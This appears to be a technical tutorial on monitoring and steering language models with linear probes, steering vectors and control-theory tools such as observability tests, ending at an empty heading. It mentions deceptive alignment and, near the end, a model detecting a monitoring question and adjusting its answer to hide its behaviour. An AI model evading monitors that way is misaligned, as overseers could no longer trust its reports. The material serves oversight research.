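# Monitoring and Steering Neural Networks from a Few Internal Readings: Probes, State Estimation and Feedback

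## The parts of a control loop around a neural network

A control loop has a sensor that measures some quantity in a running system, a rule that compares the measurement with a wanted value and chooses an action, and an actuator that carries out the action to reduce the difference. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room this way. In the loops covered here, both the sensor and the actuator are inside the network. The sensor is usually a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained to read one property from the network's internal numbers. The actuator is usually a steering vector, a list of numbers that the operator adds to those internal numbers while the network runs. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, trace work combining control theory and language models back several decades and date its acceleration to 2023.

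A control loop uses readings from inside a network because developers choose how the network learns but not what it learns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" to mean the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They also argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where good behaviour in training conceals other aims. Even while this gap remains, a control loop needs only a few internal quantities that an operator can reliably read and influence. Much of what follows depends on whether a few are enough.

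### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, each with an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). GPT-3 had 96 layers. A forward pass is one run through the stack, from the text so far to a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token.

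For each token, the network keeps a running vector that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector that stands for the token at the input) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from the stream, meaning that it takes its input through a linear map, and writes to the stream by adding its output. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes the same arrangement for individual attention heads and MLP neurons, each of which has fixed linear maps into subspaces of its own. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that an attention head at one token reads the streams of all tokens up to that one, while the MLP works on the current token only. Attention therefore carries information from one token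 to another.

This additive design is convenient for control. A linear probe computes a weighted sum,

y = w · h + b,

where h is the activation, w a list of weights as long as h, and b a constant. That is the same kind of operation by which a layer reads. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α its strength, and that is the same kind of operation by which a layer writes. Elhage and colleagues point out that information, once added, persists in its subspace unless another layer actively deletes it. A push at layer 20 can therefore still be present at layer 60.

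*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives a clear example of reading and writing on the same vector. Its method, the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. This is the direction that, averaged over many contexts, most directly affects whether the model produces that token now or later. The experimenters asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout. They replaced the part of the activation along the Soccer direction with an equal amount along the Rugby direction and let the pass continue. The model answered "Rugby". Across many such swaps in different categories, the substitute was among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

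### Two directions of change

Control theory describes a system by its state, which is everything inside it that, together with future inputs, determines its future behaviour. The state of a language model changes in two directions, which are easy to confuse because papers use "step" for both.

Within one forward pass, the activation changes from layer to layer, so the layer number serves as the time step. An 80-layer model has 80 steps, and the dynamics differ at each step because each layer has its own weights. A controller that works across layers has to act before the pass ends.

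Across passes, the weights stay the same but the state grows with each token. Nosrati and colleagues describe the state as the whole sequence of tokens so far, where each new token either comes from outside or is randomly sampled by the model. The output of one pass becomes part of the input to the next, so a model that writes text is already in a feedback loop, even without an operator. A music generator has the same loop, with frames of sound instead of tokens. In an agent (a model that calls tools or moves a robot), the natural step is an action, which may take hundreds of tokens, and the environment's response also enters the loop.

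The two directions also differ in what counts as the full state. Within a pass, the rest of the computation depends on both the current token's stream and the streams of earlier tokens, which attention in the later layers also uses. Even a perfect reading of one activation therefore captures only part of the state. Between passes, the tokens so far are enough, because the network can recompute every activation from them. With steering, the tokens are no longer enough. Software normally stores results for earlier tokens to save work, and a push that altered those results continues to affect later passes, although the text contains no record of it.

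### Why readings are sparse

The owner of a model can in principle record every activation. Storage is the obvious obstacle. Take a model with 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 values, a session of 100,000 tokens and 2 bytes per value:

80 × 8,192 × 100,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 131 GB.

One layer alone takes 1.6 GB, while the tokens, at 4 bytes each, take 0.4 MB. Readings can also be taken at places other than the stream after each layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper on interpretability tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models, uses three sites per layer: the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the stream after the MLP. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the tools, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, for models of at most 27 billion parameters. That is about 840,000 times the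 size of the session above.

Still, storage is a weaker reason than the difficulty of working out what the activations mean, which more disk space would not solve. A probe can run during the forward pass and save only one number per token. Computing that number takes 8,192 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the computation in the pass itself. An operator who later thinks of a new question can run the saved text through the model again.

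Elhage and colleagues explain why the individual values in the residual stream have no particular reason to stand for anything. The stream has no privileged basis, which means one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically with entirely different values in each coordinate. Any meaning lies in directions, and the stream holds many of them. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons in the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1.

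A sparse autoencoder can find many directions at once. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The dictionaries of McDougall and colleagues hold from about 16,000 to about a million directions, and the target number in use at a time ranges from 10 to 150. They say that a comprehensive set takes more resources to train than probes or steering vectors. Somebody also has to work out what each direction stands for.

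The Jacobian lens instead starts with directions that are each already linked to a word, and these account for only a small share of the activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that no more than about 25 such directions are meaningfully active at once, that together they never account for more than 10% of the variance of the activations, and that the readouts are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The 10% figure applies to one method, limited to concepts that fit in a single token, so it should not be taken as a ceiling on what probes can read. In the same study, the model's next-word predictions respected the tense of a passage even though the label "past" was absent from the readout, so the tense was evidently represented somewhere else.

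A component with a small share of the variance can still have a large influence. The experimenters split their vectors for various concepts into the part that the lens could name, a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. With both parts scaled to equal size, swapping one concept for another along the first part put the substitute among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the second. This ratio may not hold for other behaviour, because the experiment tested what the model reports in words, which the lens was built around. In the 80-layer model, an operator with 20 probes has only 20 numbers per token out of 655,360, but the result makes a control loop based on so few readings look more promising than that count alone would suggest.

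### The notation and a two-variable example

Engineers write the standard linear model of a system in two lines:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The first line gives the next state as the present state x, transformed by the matrix A, plus a push of size u in the direction B. The second gives the reading y, the part or mixture of the state that the matrix C picks out. If C has fewer independent rows than the state has variables, a single reading does not determine the full state.

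A network is not linear, so for a network A is an approximation that holds near the course the computation would otherwise take. It is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, of one layer or one pass. For a layer that adds its output to the stream, A is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of that output, which is another way of putting the persistence that Elhage and colleagues describe. In the 80-layer model a single such matrix for one token has 67 million entries. A much smaller system is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong:

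```
p(t+1) = 0.9 p(t) + 0.5 q(t) + u(t)
q(t+1) = 0.8 q(t)
y(t)   = p(t)
```

The sensor measures p, and the push acts only on p. Nothing measures q, which shrinks by a fifth at every step and feeds into p.

| Symbol | Role | In a language model | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | state | residual stream, or everything so far | p and q |
| A | change without a push | effect of a layer or a pass | [[0.9, 0.5], [0, 0.8]] |
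| B | where the push enters | steering vector | [1, 0], as a column |
| u | size of the push | steering strength | one number per step |
| C | what the sensor picks up | probe weights | [1, 0] |
| y | reading | probe output | p |

Suppose the operator wants p to stay at 0, where it starts, and believes that q starts at 1 when it actually starts at 2. An open-loop operator fixes the pushes in advance at −0.5, −0.4, −0.32 and so on. These would exactly cancel the effect of a q that started at 1, but they cancel only half the effect of the actual q. The rest drives p up to 1.35 by the sixth step, after which p falls slowly. A closed-loop operator makes each push depend on the current reading, for example u(t) = −0.9 p(t). In this case p jumps to 1.0 at the first step, because the rule cannot respond to q until q has moved p, but it is down to 0.33 by the sixth. The total deviation over all steps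 is 25 in the open loop and 5 in the closed loop. If the operator had been right about q, the open loop would have done better, with a total deviation of 0 compared with 2.5 for the closed loop.

Prompting is the familiar open-loop intervention on a language model, and both Nosrati and colleagues and *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) classify it as open loop. (A user who reads the answer and rewrites the prompt closes the loop by hand.) Activation steering is harder to classify. Nosrati and colleagues place it in general under state feedback, but their formula adds a fixed vector at a fixed strength, regardless of the activation. By the ordinary definition that is open loop, even though the intervention happens inside the network. Their account of LiSeCo (linear semantic control) does describe feedback, because a linear probe at each layer scores the activation and the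 method corrects the activation only if the score lies outside an allowed range.

### The order of the work

Building such a loop takes five steps, in this order: measure, estimate, decide, push and check. Measuring means choosing layers and tokens and training probes there. For a linear model such as the one above, a standard calculation called the observability test shows whether readings taken over time could determine the rest of the state.

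Estimation combines successive readings to infer a quantity that no sensor measures. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to bring a moving mass to rest at a target, giving it the mass's position but not its velocity. The network first learned to push the mass toward the target based on its position alone, which produced growing oscillations. Changing the strength of the push would not have helped, because a push of −k times the position multiplies the size of the oscillation at each step by √(1 + k), which exceeds 1 for every positive k. The motion became stable only once the network had learned to infer velocity.

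The decision step turns the estimate into an action, which may be an alarm for a human reviewer or a push of a certain size. A push also needs a direction, and a controller that holds a reading at a target has to recompute the size of the push as the reading changes. The last step is to check the assembled loop while it runs, because parts that look sound separately can fail together. Ger and Barak also trained an identical network in open loop, to imitate a competent one on random inputs. Partway through training, its error on the live task rose sharply and later fell, but the imitation error improved only slightly during that fall.

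## Choosing where to measure

An 80-layer model processing 1,000 tokens has 80,000 places to take a reading, and a control loop will use only a handful of them. A probe at one place may detect the wanted property directly, but only an experiment can show whether it does. Several readings together may also determine a quantity that none of them contains alone. Control theory has an exact test for this in linear systems.

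### The rank test

A system is observable if readings over a finite time are enough to work out its state. Take the linear model x(t+1) = A x(t), y(t) = C x(t). (Known pushes make no difference here, because the operator can subtract their effect.) The first reading equals C x(0), the next CA x(0), and the one after that CA² x(0). Stacking these matrices gives the observability matrix:

```
O = [ C
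      CA
      CA²
      ...
      CA^(n−1) ]
```

The system is observable exactly when O has rank n (n linearly independent rows), where n is the number of state variables. Higher powers of A cannot add an independent row because they are linear combinations of the lower ones.

In the two-variable example, where the sensor measures p and nothing measures q, the rows are [1, 0] and [0.9, 0.5]. The rank is 2, so the system is observable, and the operator can solve for the hidden variable by hand:

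q(0) = (y(1) − 0.9 y(0) − u(0)) / 0.5

If the 0.5 coupling is 0 instead, q no longer feeds into p. The rows become [1, 0] and [0.9, 0], and the rank drops to 1. The readings are the same whether q starts at 2 or at 2,000, so no observer (an algorithm that estimates the state from successive readings) can recover q.

In a transformer each layer has its own matrix, so within one forward pass the stack becomes C₀, C₁A₀, C₂A₁A₀ and so on. An operator with 20 readings per token gets at most 20 independent rows, while one token's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so the readings can't determine the full state. Usually the operator wants only one quantity, a weighted sum w · x, and can check whether the readings determine it by adding w to O as an extra row. The quantity is a combination of the readings exactly when the rank stays the same.

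### How observable: the Gramian

The rank test gives only a yes or a no. The observability Gramian is a graded version. It adds up the contributions of all the readings in one matrix:

W = CᵀC + (CA)ᵀ(CA) + (CA²)ᵀ(CA²) + …

If the starting state changes by a vector v, the total squared change in the readings is vᵀWv, where W is the observability Gramian. For a unit change along an eigenvector of W, this total equals the eigenvalue. *Sensor Placement on a Cantilever Beam Using Observability Gramians* (Brace, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) uses the smallest eigenvalue to find the motion of a vibrating beam that its strain sensors register least.

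Over two steps, the two-variable example gives W = [[1.81, 0.45], [0.45, 0.25]], with eigenvalues of about 1.93 and 0.13. The eigenvector for the smaller eigenvalue points mostly along q. Reducing the coupling from 0.5 to 0.05 leaves the rank at 2 but lowers the smaller eigenvalue to about 0.0014.

If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the estimate along a direction with eigenvalue λ has an error of about σ/√λ. With σ = 0.1, the error is 0.28 for the stronger coupling and 2.7 for the weaker. Since q is only 2, with the weaker coupling the estimate of q is too noisy to be useful, even though q is technically observable. Ten readings reduce the error for the weaker coupling to about 0.46, provided that A is exactly right and nothing else disturbs the system.

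Engineers often reduce the Gramian to a single number. One such number is the unobservability index, which is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue. It rises from about 8 to about 720 when the coupling weakens. Another is the condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Brace and colleagues warn that the condition number can improve just because the largest eigenvalue falls, which means the best-measured direction is measured less well.

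A and C describe a nonlinear system only approximately, so engineers can estimate its Gramian from trial runs. In *Sensor Placement for Flapping Wing Model Using Stochastic Observability Gramians*, Boyacıoğlu, Bergbreiter and colleagues (2024) do this for a simulated hawkmoth wing. They run the system once with one state variable raised by a small amount ε and once with it lowered by ε, then take the difference between the two sets of readings. After doing this for every variable, they multiply the differences pairwise, sum over time and divide by 4ε² to get the empirical Gramian.

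The method takes two runs per variable, or 16,384 runs for a stream of 8,192 values. If the network has few probes, it takes less computation to run one backward pass per reading, which gives that reading's derivatives with respect to all 8,192 values. Either way, the result holds only near one input, so the operator has to repeat the calculation over many texts.

In a nonlinear system, observability can also depend on the control input. Boyacıoğlu and colleagues model an aircraft that flies at a constant airspeed and measures only its position, from which the operator has to estimate the wind. In straight flight, the positions give two components of velocity, but there are three unknowns: the heading and two components of wind. Once the aircraft turns at a known rate, the operator can work out the heading from the change in velocity, and then the wind. A sensor layout chosen for a neural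 network with steering off therefore needs checking again with steering on.

### Choosing the fewest sensors

Trying every combination of sensors soon becomes impossible, since there are about 24 million ways to choose 5 layers out of 80. Dey, Balachandran and Chatterjee (2017), in *Efficient Constrained Sensor Placement for Observability of Linear Systems via Greedy Algorithms*, consider only which entries of A and C are non-zero. They show that finding the fewest sensors that make the system observable within a given number of steps is NP-complete. A fast exact method that works in every case is therefore unlikely, because it would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found one.

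Their alternative is a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the sensor that makes the most additional state variables observable. Choosing 5 sensors out of 80 takes 390 trials. The algorithm has guarantees because sensors have diminishing returns, meaning that a sensor never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. To make all d state variables observable, the algorithm uses at most 1 + ln d times the minimum number of sensors. With a fixed number of sensors, it makes at least 63% as many variables observable as the best choice would. Both results assume that each variable directly affects its own next value, which the additive residual stream more or less ensures.

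On a model of a power grid with 407 state variables, 14 sensors chosen by the greedy algorithm were enough when the operator could wait for about 30 readings from each. That wait is close to the minimum for 14 sensors, since 29 readings from each would give only 406, one fewer than the number of state variables. The algorithm's guarantee alone would allow seven times the minimum number of sensors.

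Two things limit the use of this for language models. First, almost every entry in a layer's Jacobian is non-zero, and a test that checks only for non-zero entries doesn't distinguish a coupling of 0.05 from one of 0.5. Second, adding probes need not give diminishing returns in accuracy. One probe might return the wanted property plus a large disturbance, and another the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives the property exactly, but each probe is nearly useless by itself, so a greedy search could pass over both.

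### Which layer and which token

Researchers therefore usually train probes at several layers of a language model and compare them. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, did this at OpenAI on a version of ChatGPT-4o. Their four tasks were detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They trained a separate logistic regression on the residual stream at each of several evenly spaced layers. A layer at about 75% of the model's depth was roughly optimal. They mention only a training set and a test set, so they probably chose the layer using the same examples they used for later scores, which would slightly inflate those scores.

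More surprisingly, Tillman and Mossing found that averaging normalised activations over all tokens worked substantially worse than reading the last token alone. Taking the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens also made the probe worse, which fits the residual stream's lack of a privileged basis. When they first converted the activations into sparse autoencoder features, taking the maximum over tokens helped considerably on most tasks. The exception was film reviews, where reading the last token worked better.

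An operator can also create a better place to read. Tillman and Mossing appended a question to the text, such as whether the passage contained violence, and took their reading at the question's last token. The advantage of this "prompted probing" over ordinary last-token probing was clearest when there were few labelled examples. Unlike an ordinary probe, it requires the model to process extra tokens, and how many depends on where the added wording goes. Suppose there are ten questions of 40 tokens each about a passage of 500 tokens. If each question also needs an introduction before the passage, the model has to process the passage ten times, for a total of at least 5,400 tokens. If all the wording comes after the passage, the questions can share one pass over it, and the total is 900. Tillman and Mossing found that putting all the wording after the passage worked almost as well.

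### Does the architecture decide?

A layer sweep assumes that some layer contains the signal, but Carmichael (2026) argues in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that in some models no layer does. The paper uses "observability" in a different sense from the rank test, to mean how much better a linear probe at one layer can predict the model's errors than the model's own confidence does.

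Carmichael measures error by the loss at each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The procedure first fits the loss using two simple quantities, the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the activation vector. It then labels each token by whether its loss is above or below this fit, and trains a linear probe to predict the label. The final score is the rank correlation between probe output and loss after removing what the two simple quantities explain. A stricter version also removes whatever a small network can predict from the last layer.

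Controlling for confidence and vector length lowers the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289 in GPT-2 and by an average of 60% across 14 models. An operator who skips this check may add a probe that mostly repeats a number already available at the output.

The main experiment uses Pythia, a family of open models trained with the same recipe at eight sizes. Two of the sizes have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and both score close to 0.1, as does a version of the larger one trained on deduplicated data. The other six sizes score between 0.21 and 0.38. Neither reading a different layer nor using a nonlinear probe brought the low scores up to that range.

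| Model | Layers | Heads | Stream width | Carmichael's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.093 |

Training checkpoints show that the signal was present at first. Pythia 1B and 1.4B both scored about 0.3 early on, then dipped below 0.15 around step 16,000. The 1B model recovered, but the 1.4B model ended at 0.106, even though by then it predicted text better than the 1B model.

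The title claims more than these results support. Pythia 6.9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, the same number of heads and the same width, yet their scores range from 0.093 to 0.313. Carmichael accepts that the training recipe shifts which models lose the signal. Within Pythia, no other size has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data cannot separate the effects of the two. Learning rate and batch size also change with model size. The repeated runs behind each score vary only the probe's random start, so they do not test whether a second Pythia 1.4B trained on the same data would score similarly. The reported p-value of 0.036 is the lowest that a comparison of two models with six can give, and it is valid only if the grouping was chosen before anyone saw the scores.

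The practical benefit is also small where Carmichael measured it. When each method flagged 20% of tokens, the errors that the GPT-2 probe caught and confidence missed made up 14.9% of all errors, compared with 13.0% for flags placed at random. On fluent falsehoods from a question-answering test, the AUC in three models was between 0.50 and 0.57. It is unknown whether a signal for deception or refusal disappears in the same models. An operator can conclude from the study that the layer that works in one model does not indicate which layer will work in another, and that a sweep of the layers may find none that works.

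### Models with an explicit state

Mamba is a family of language models that use no attention. Each layer carries a state of fixed size from token to token:

h(k) = A(k) h(k−1) + B(k) x(k)

y(k) = C(k) h(k)

These are the equations of the standard linear model, with matrices that change with the text. For a given text, an operator can read off the matrices and compute a layer's Gramian exactly. In the original Mamba, A is diagonal, so the components of the state decay separately. An operator who reads only the sum of two components at each step can still distinguish them if they decay at different rates. With rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the Gramian has rank 2, but its smaller eigenvalue over two steps is only 0.003. With equal rates, the rank is 1.

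*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) proposes a single "influence score" for each input token. The score for token k adds up the size of C(j) × (the A matrices in between) × B(k) over every output j from k onwards. B determines how strongly the token moves the state (controllability), and C determines how much of the state reaches the output (observability). One backward sweep over the text computes all the scores. The algorithm uses absolute values, so effects that would cancel in the model add up in the score.

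Mabrok and Zafari tested three Mamba models, one with 130 million parameters and two with 2.8 billion. The score was higher in the last third of the layers than in the first third, by a factor of 11.4 in the small model and 6.7 and 6.3 in the large ones. These ratios are weak evidence for reading late layers, because the score ranks input tokens within a layer and does not correct for differences in scale between layers. It also combines controllability and observability in one number, so a low score can mean either that a token barely moves the state or that it moves a part of the state that barely reaches the output. The results also need confirmation, because the abstract reports higher scores for content words than for function words in only one of the models, while the results section reports this for all three.

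### A placement procedure

Timing is the first consideration in choosing where to measure. Within one forward pass, a reading at layer 60 can guide a push at layer 65, but a push at layer 20 can use that reading only from the next token onwards. An operator who wants to correct the current token therefore needs a probe at an earlier layer than the push, even if a later layer gives a more accurate reading.

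The next step is to sweep across the layers using held-out data, split into parts for training the probes, choosing the layer and computing the final score. All tokens from one document should go in the same part. Carmichael's selection method is a reasonable example to follow. It trains one probe at every layer and keeps the best four layers within the first 80% of the depth, plus the best overall. It then retrains the probe at each of these layers from seven new random starts and picks the layer with the highest average score. On separate test data, the scores differed from the original ones by 4.3% on average and by 14.1% at most. In models that kept the signal, the best layer was anywhere from 18% to 81% of the way through, so 75% is only a starting guess. The top three layers usually differed very little, and when layers are that close, the earliest leaves the most room to steer the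 network afterwards.

A probe can also miss a layer's signal because it had too little training data. In the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, the signal stayed near Carmichael's detection floor with up to 450 training tokens per dimension of the stream and appeared at around 600. The low estimates were very consistent across random starts, so they looked reliable. For a stream of 8,192 values, 600 tokens per dimension would be about 4.9 million tokens. Labeling that many is easy when the label comes from the text itself, as it does for loss, but expensive when people have to do it. A sweep should therefore include a second run with more data before the operator rules out a layer.

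Neither Tillman and Mossing nor Carmichael tested whether reading several layers works better than reading one, since each of their probes reads a single layer. The operator has to compare the two on the data at hand, and should train both probes on the same examples. Because information persists in the residual stream, neighbouring layers hold largely the same information, so a distant layer is the better candidate for a second reading. The gain from adding it should exceed the variation between random starts and between samples of documents.

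Each added reading has drawbacks, even though the probe itself takes very little computation. A probe that reads two full layers has twice as many weights to fit as a probe that reads one, and may need correspondingly more labelled data. Using separate probes that can each raise an alarm also increases false alarms. If five probes have independent errors and a false-alarm rate of 1% each, their combined rate is 4.9%. A fair test of an added reading therefore compares how many real cases the loop catches with and without it, at the same total false-alarm rate.

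## Training a probe and checking what it reads

A fitting procedure finds a direction that separates two groups of activations. That direction may correspond to the property the operator cares about, or to anything else that differed between the groups, such as the topic, the instructions in the prompt or the last punctuation mark. Fitting the probe takes a few lines of code, and most of the effort goes into choosing the examples and testing the result.

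### Labels and recordings

The operator first has to define the property narrowly enough that two people would label the same reply the same way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it gets right at other times. The second condition excludes errors caused by missing knowledge. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, apply a similar filter to spam detection, keeping only the emails that the model classifies correctly when asked directly. This also removes emails that are hard for the model to classify, so their probes probably score higher than they would on an ordinary mailbox.

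For their probe on factual questions, Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. They also put all the answers to a question in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a probe could score well by recognising the question.

Published labels need checking too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used three language models to label 1,000 sentences from a standard data set on grammar. The majority label differed from the published one for 25% of the sentences. Some of the models' labels may be wrong, but many of the disputed sentences that the data set marks as grammatical are clearly ungrammatical.

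The recorded activations should come from text in the same format as the text the probe will be used on. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, trained a probe on bare statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, then applied it to chat replies. Its AUC was 0.63. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When they instead presented the same statements as a chat model's replies and took the reading at the token that ends the reply, the AUC rose to 0.90. Since they changed the format and the token together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

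### Two ways to fit the weights

Logistic regression turns the weighted sum from a linear probe into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each training example has an activation hᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. The procedure chooses w and b to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength. Each example's effect on the weights is proportional to pᵢ − yᵢ, so the examples the probe gets most wrong have the most influence.

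The penalty matters because activations have so many dimensions. With 1,000 examples and a stream of 8,192 values, some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training data is therefore not evidence that the activations encode the label. Tillman and Mossing got their best results on raw activations with a penalty a thousand times as strong as their software's default.

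The difference in means needs no optimisation at all. The operator averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here every example in a class counts equally. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use this method to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and they also give a corrected version,

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Statisticians know the corrected version as linear discriminant analysis. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, it is the best linear detector.

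### A useful feature that carries no information

A case with two features shows what the correction does. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 0), so that the second feature has the same average in both classes. Each feature has a variance of 1 within each class, and the correlation between them is 0.8:

```
μ₊ − μ₋ = [1, 0]        Σ = [ 1    0.8 ]
                            [ 0.8  1   ]
```

The difference-in-means probe reads only the first feature, so the class means are d = 1 standard deviation apart. For normally distributed readings, AUC = Φ(d/√2) ≈ 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

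The corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). The class means still differ by 1 along this direction, but the variance falls to 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8² = 0.36. The standard deviation is therefore 0.6, so d = 1.67 and the AUC rises to 0.88. The second feature can't detect the class by itself (its AUC is exactly 0.5), but it carries most of the noise in the first feature, and subtracting 0.8 times it from the first removes that shared noise.

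| Probe direction | AUC | Positives caught at 1% false positives | AUC if the correlation drops to 0 | AUC if it becomes −0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.76 | 9% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 25% | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The corrected probe depends on a relationship between the features that may not hold on new data. If the relationship changes, the simpler probe does better, as the last two columns show.

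Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call the second feature a suppressor variable and give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model still uses age to adjust the reading. A large weight in a probe therefore doesn't show that the feature has anything to do with the property. (It also means that a good direction for detecting a property may be a poor one for steering.)

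Logistic regression makes a similar adjustment, which Marks and Tegmark regard as a weakness if the aim is to find the direction that represents truth. They found the two methods about equally accurate for classification. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also compares probes on true and false statements. Logistic regression and the support vector machine, another linear method, were the most accurate, the difference in means did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse.

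The full correction is hard to apply to a language model. For 8,192 values, Σ has about 33.6 million distinct entries, and an estimate of it from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. An operator with a few hundred examples has to simplify Σ, use penalised logistic regression or settle for the plain difference in means.

### Held-out data and error rates

A random split into training and test data measures how well the probe works on data like its training data. The last two columns of the table above are a reason to also hold out a different kind of data, chosen according to how the probe might fail. Tillman and Mossing trained on English passages and tested on other languages. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* trains probes on lies that the model tells under instruction and tests them on other kinds of lies, including one in which the model denies knowing an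 answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose.

AUC is convenient for comparing probes because it does not depend on a threshold. But an alarm needs one, and in a loop that runs all day its false-alarm rate must be low. Reports on a probe should therefore also give its recall, the share of real cases it catches, at a fixed false-positive rate such as 1%. In the two-feature example, the corrected probe has a respectable AUC of 0.88 but misses three quarters of the positives at a 1% false-positive rate.

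Measuring recall at a 1% false-positive rate takes more negative examples than many test sets contain. Tillman and Mossing's harassment test set has 373 passages without harassment, so the 1% threshold would depend on the three or four highest-scoring ones.

### Sparse-autoencoder features and prompted probing

A probe can read the dictionary features that a sparse autoencoder finds in an activation, rather than the raw activation. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, so a probe built on them might need fewer examples and pick up fewer spurious correlations in the data.

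Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the classes. The alternatives were five ordinary methods on raw activations. They chose the best method for each task on validation data, then checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the candidates improved the test score. With plenty of data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also brought no meaningful gain with scarce data or unbalanced classes, and with wrong labels they did no better than logistic regression on raw activations.

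They often did worse on shifted data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it responded to the English words.

Tillman and Mossing reached a more favourable conclusion. They recommend autoencoder probes when the operator has plenty of labelled data but cannot spare extra computation while the model runs. Part of the disagreement comes from their comparison, in which the autoencoder probes used every token in the passage but the raw probe used only the last one. In a similar comparison on 60 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder probes beat raw probes 19.6% of the time. That fell to 8.7% when the raw probes could also combine tokens. The rest of the disagreement may come from the tasks or from the autoencoder, since Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on the model's own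 chat format.

The evidence is stronger for prompted probing, which appends a question to the input. Tillman and Mossing found it the most data-efficient of their methods overall. In four comparisons on shifted data, it always matched or beat an ordinary last-token probe that had the same score on familiar data, while the autoencoder probe did worse than the ordinary probe in two of the four. Combining the two techniques added little.

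Anyone who appends a question could also use the model's answer directly, without training a probe. That was a strong baseline, but all the probes beat it with enough labelled data, and by a wide margin at detecting wrong answers to factual questions. Tillman and Mossing note that a model that had learned to hide its own behaviour might detect that the appended question is a check and adjust its response. A plain probe avoids this risk because it adds no text.

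### Training on very few positive examples

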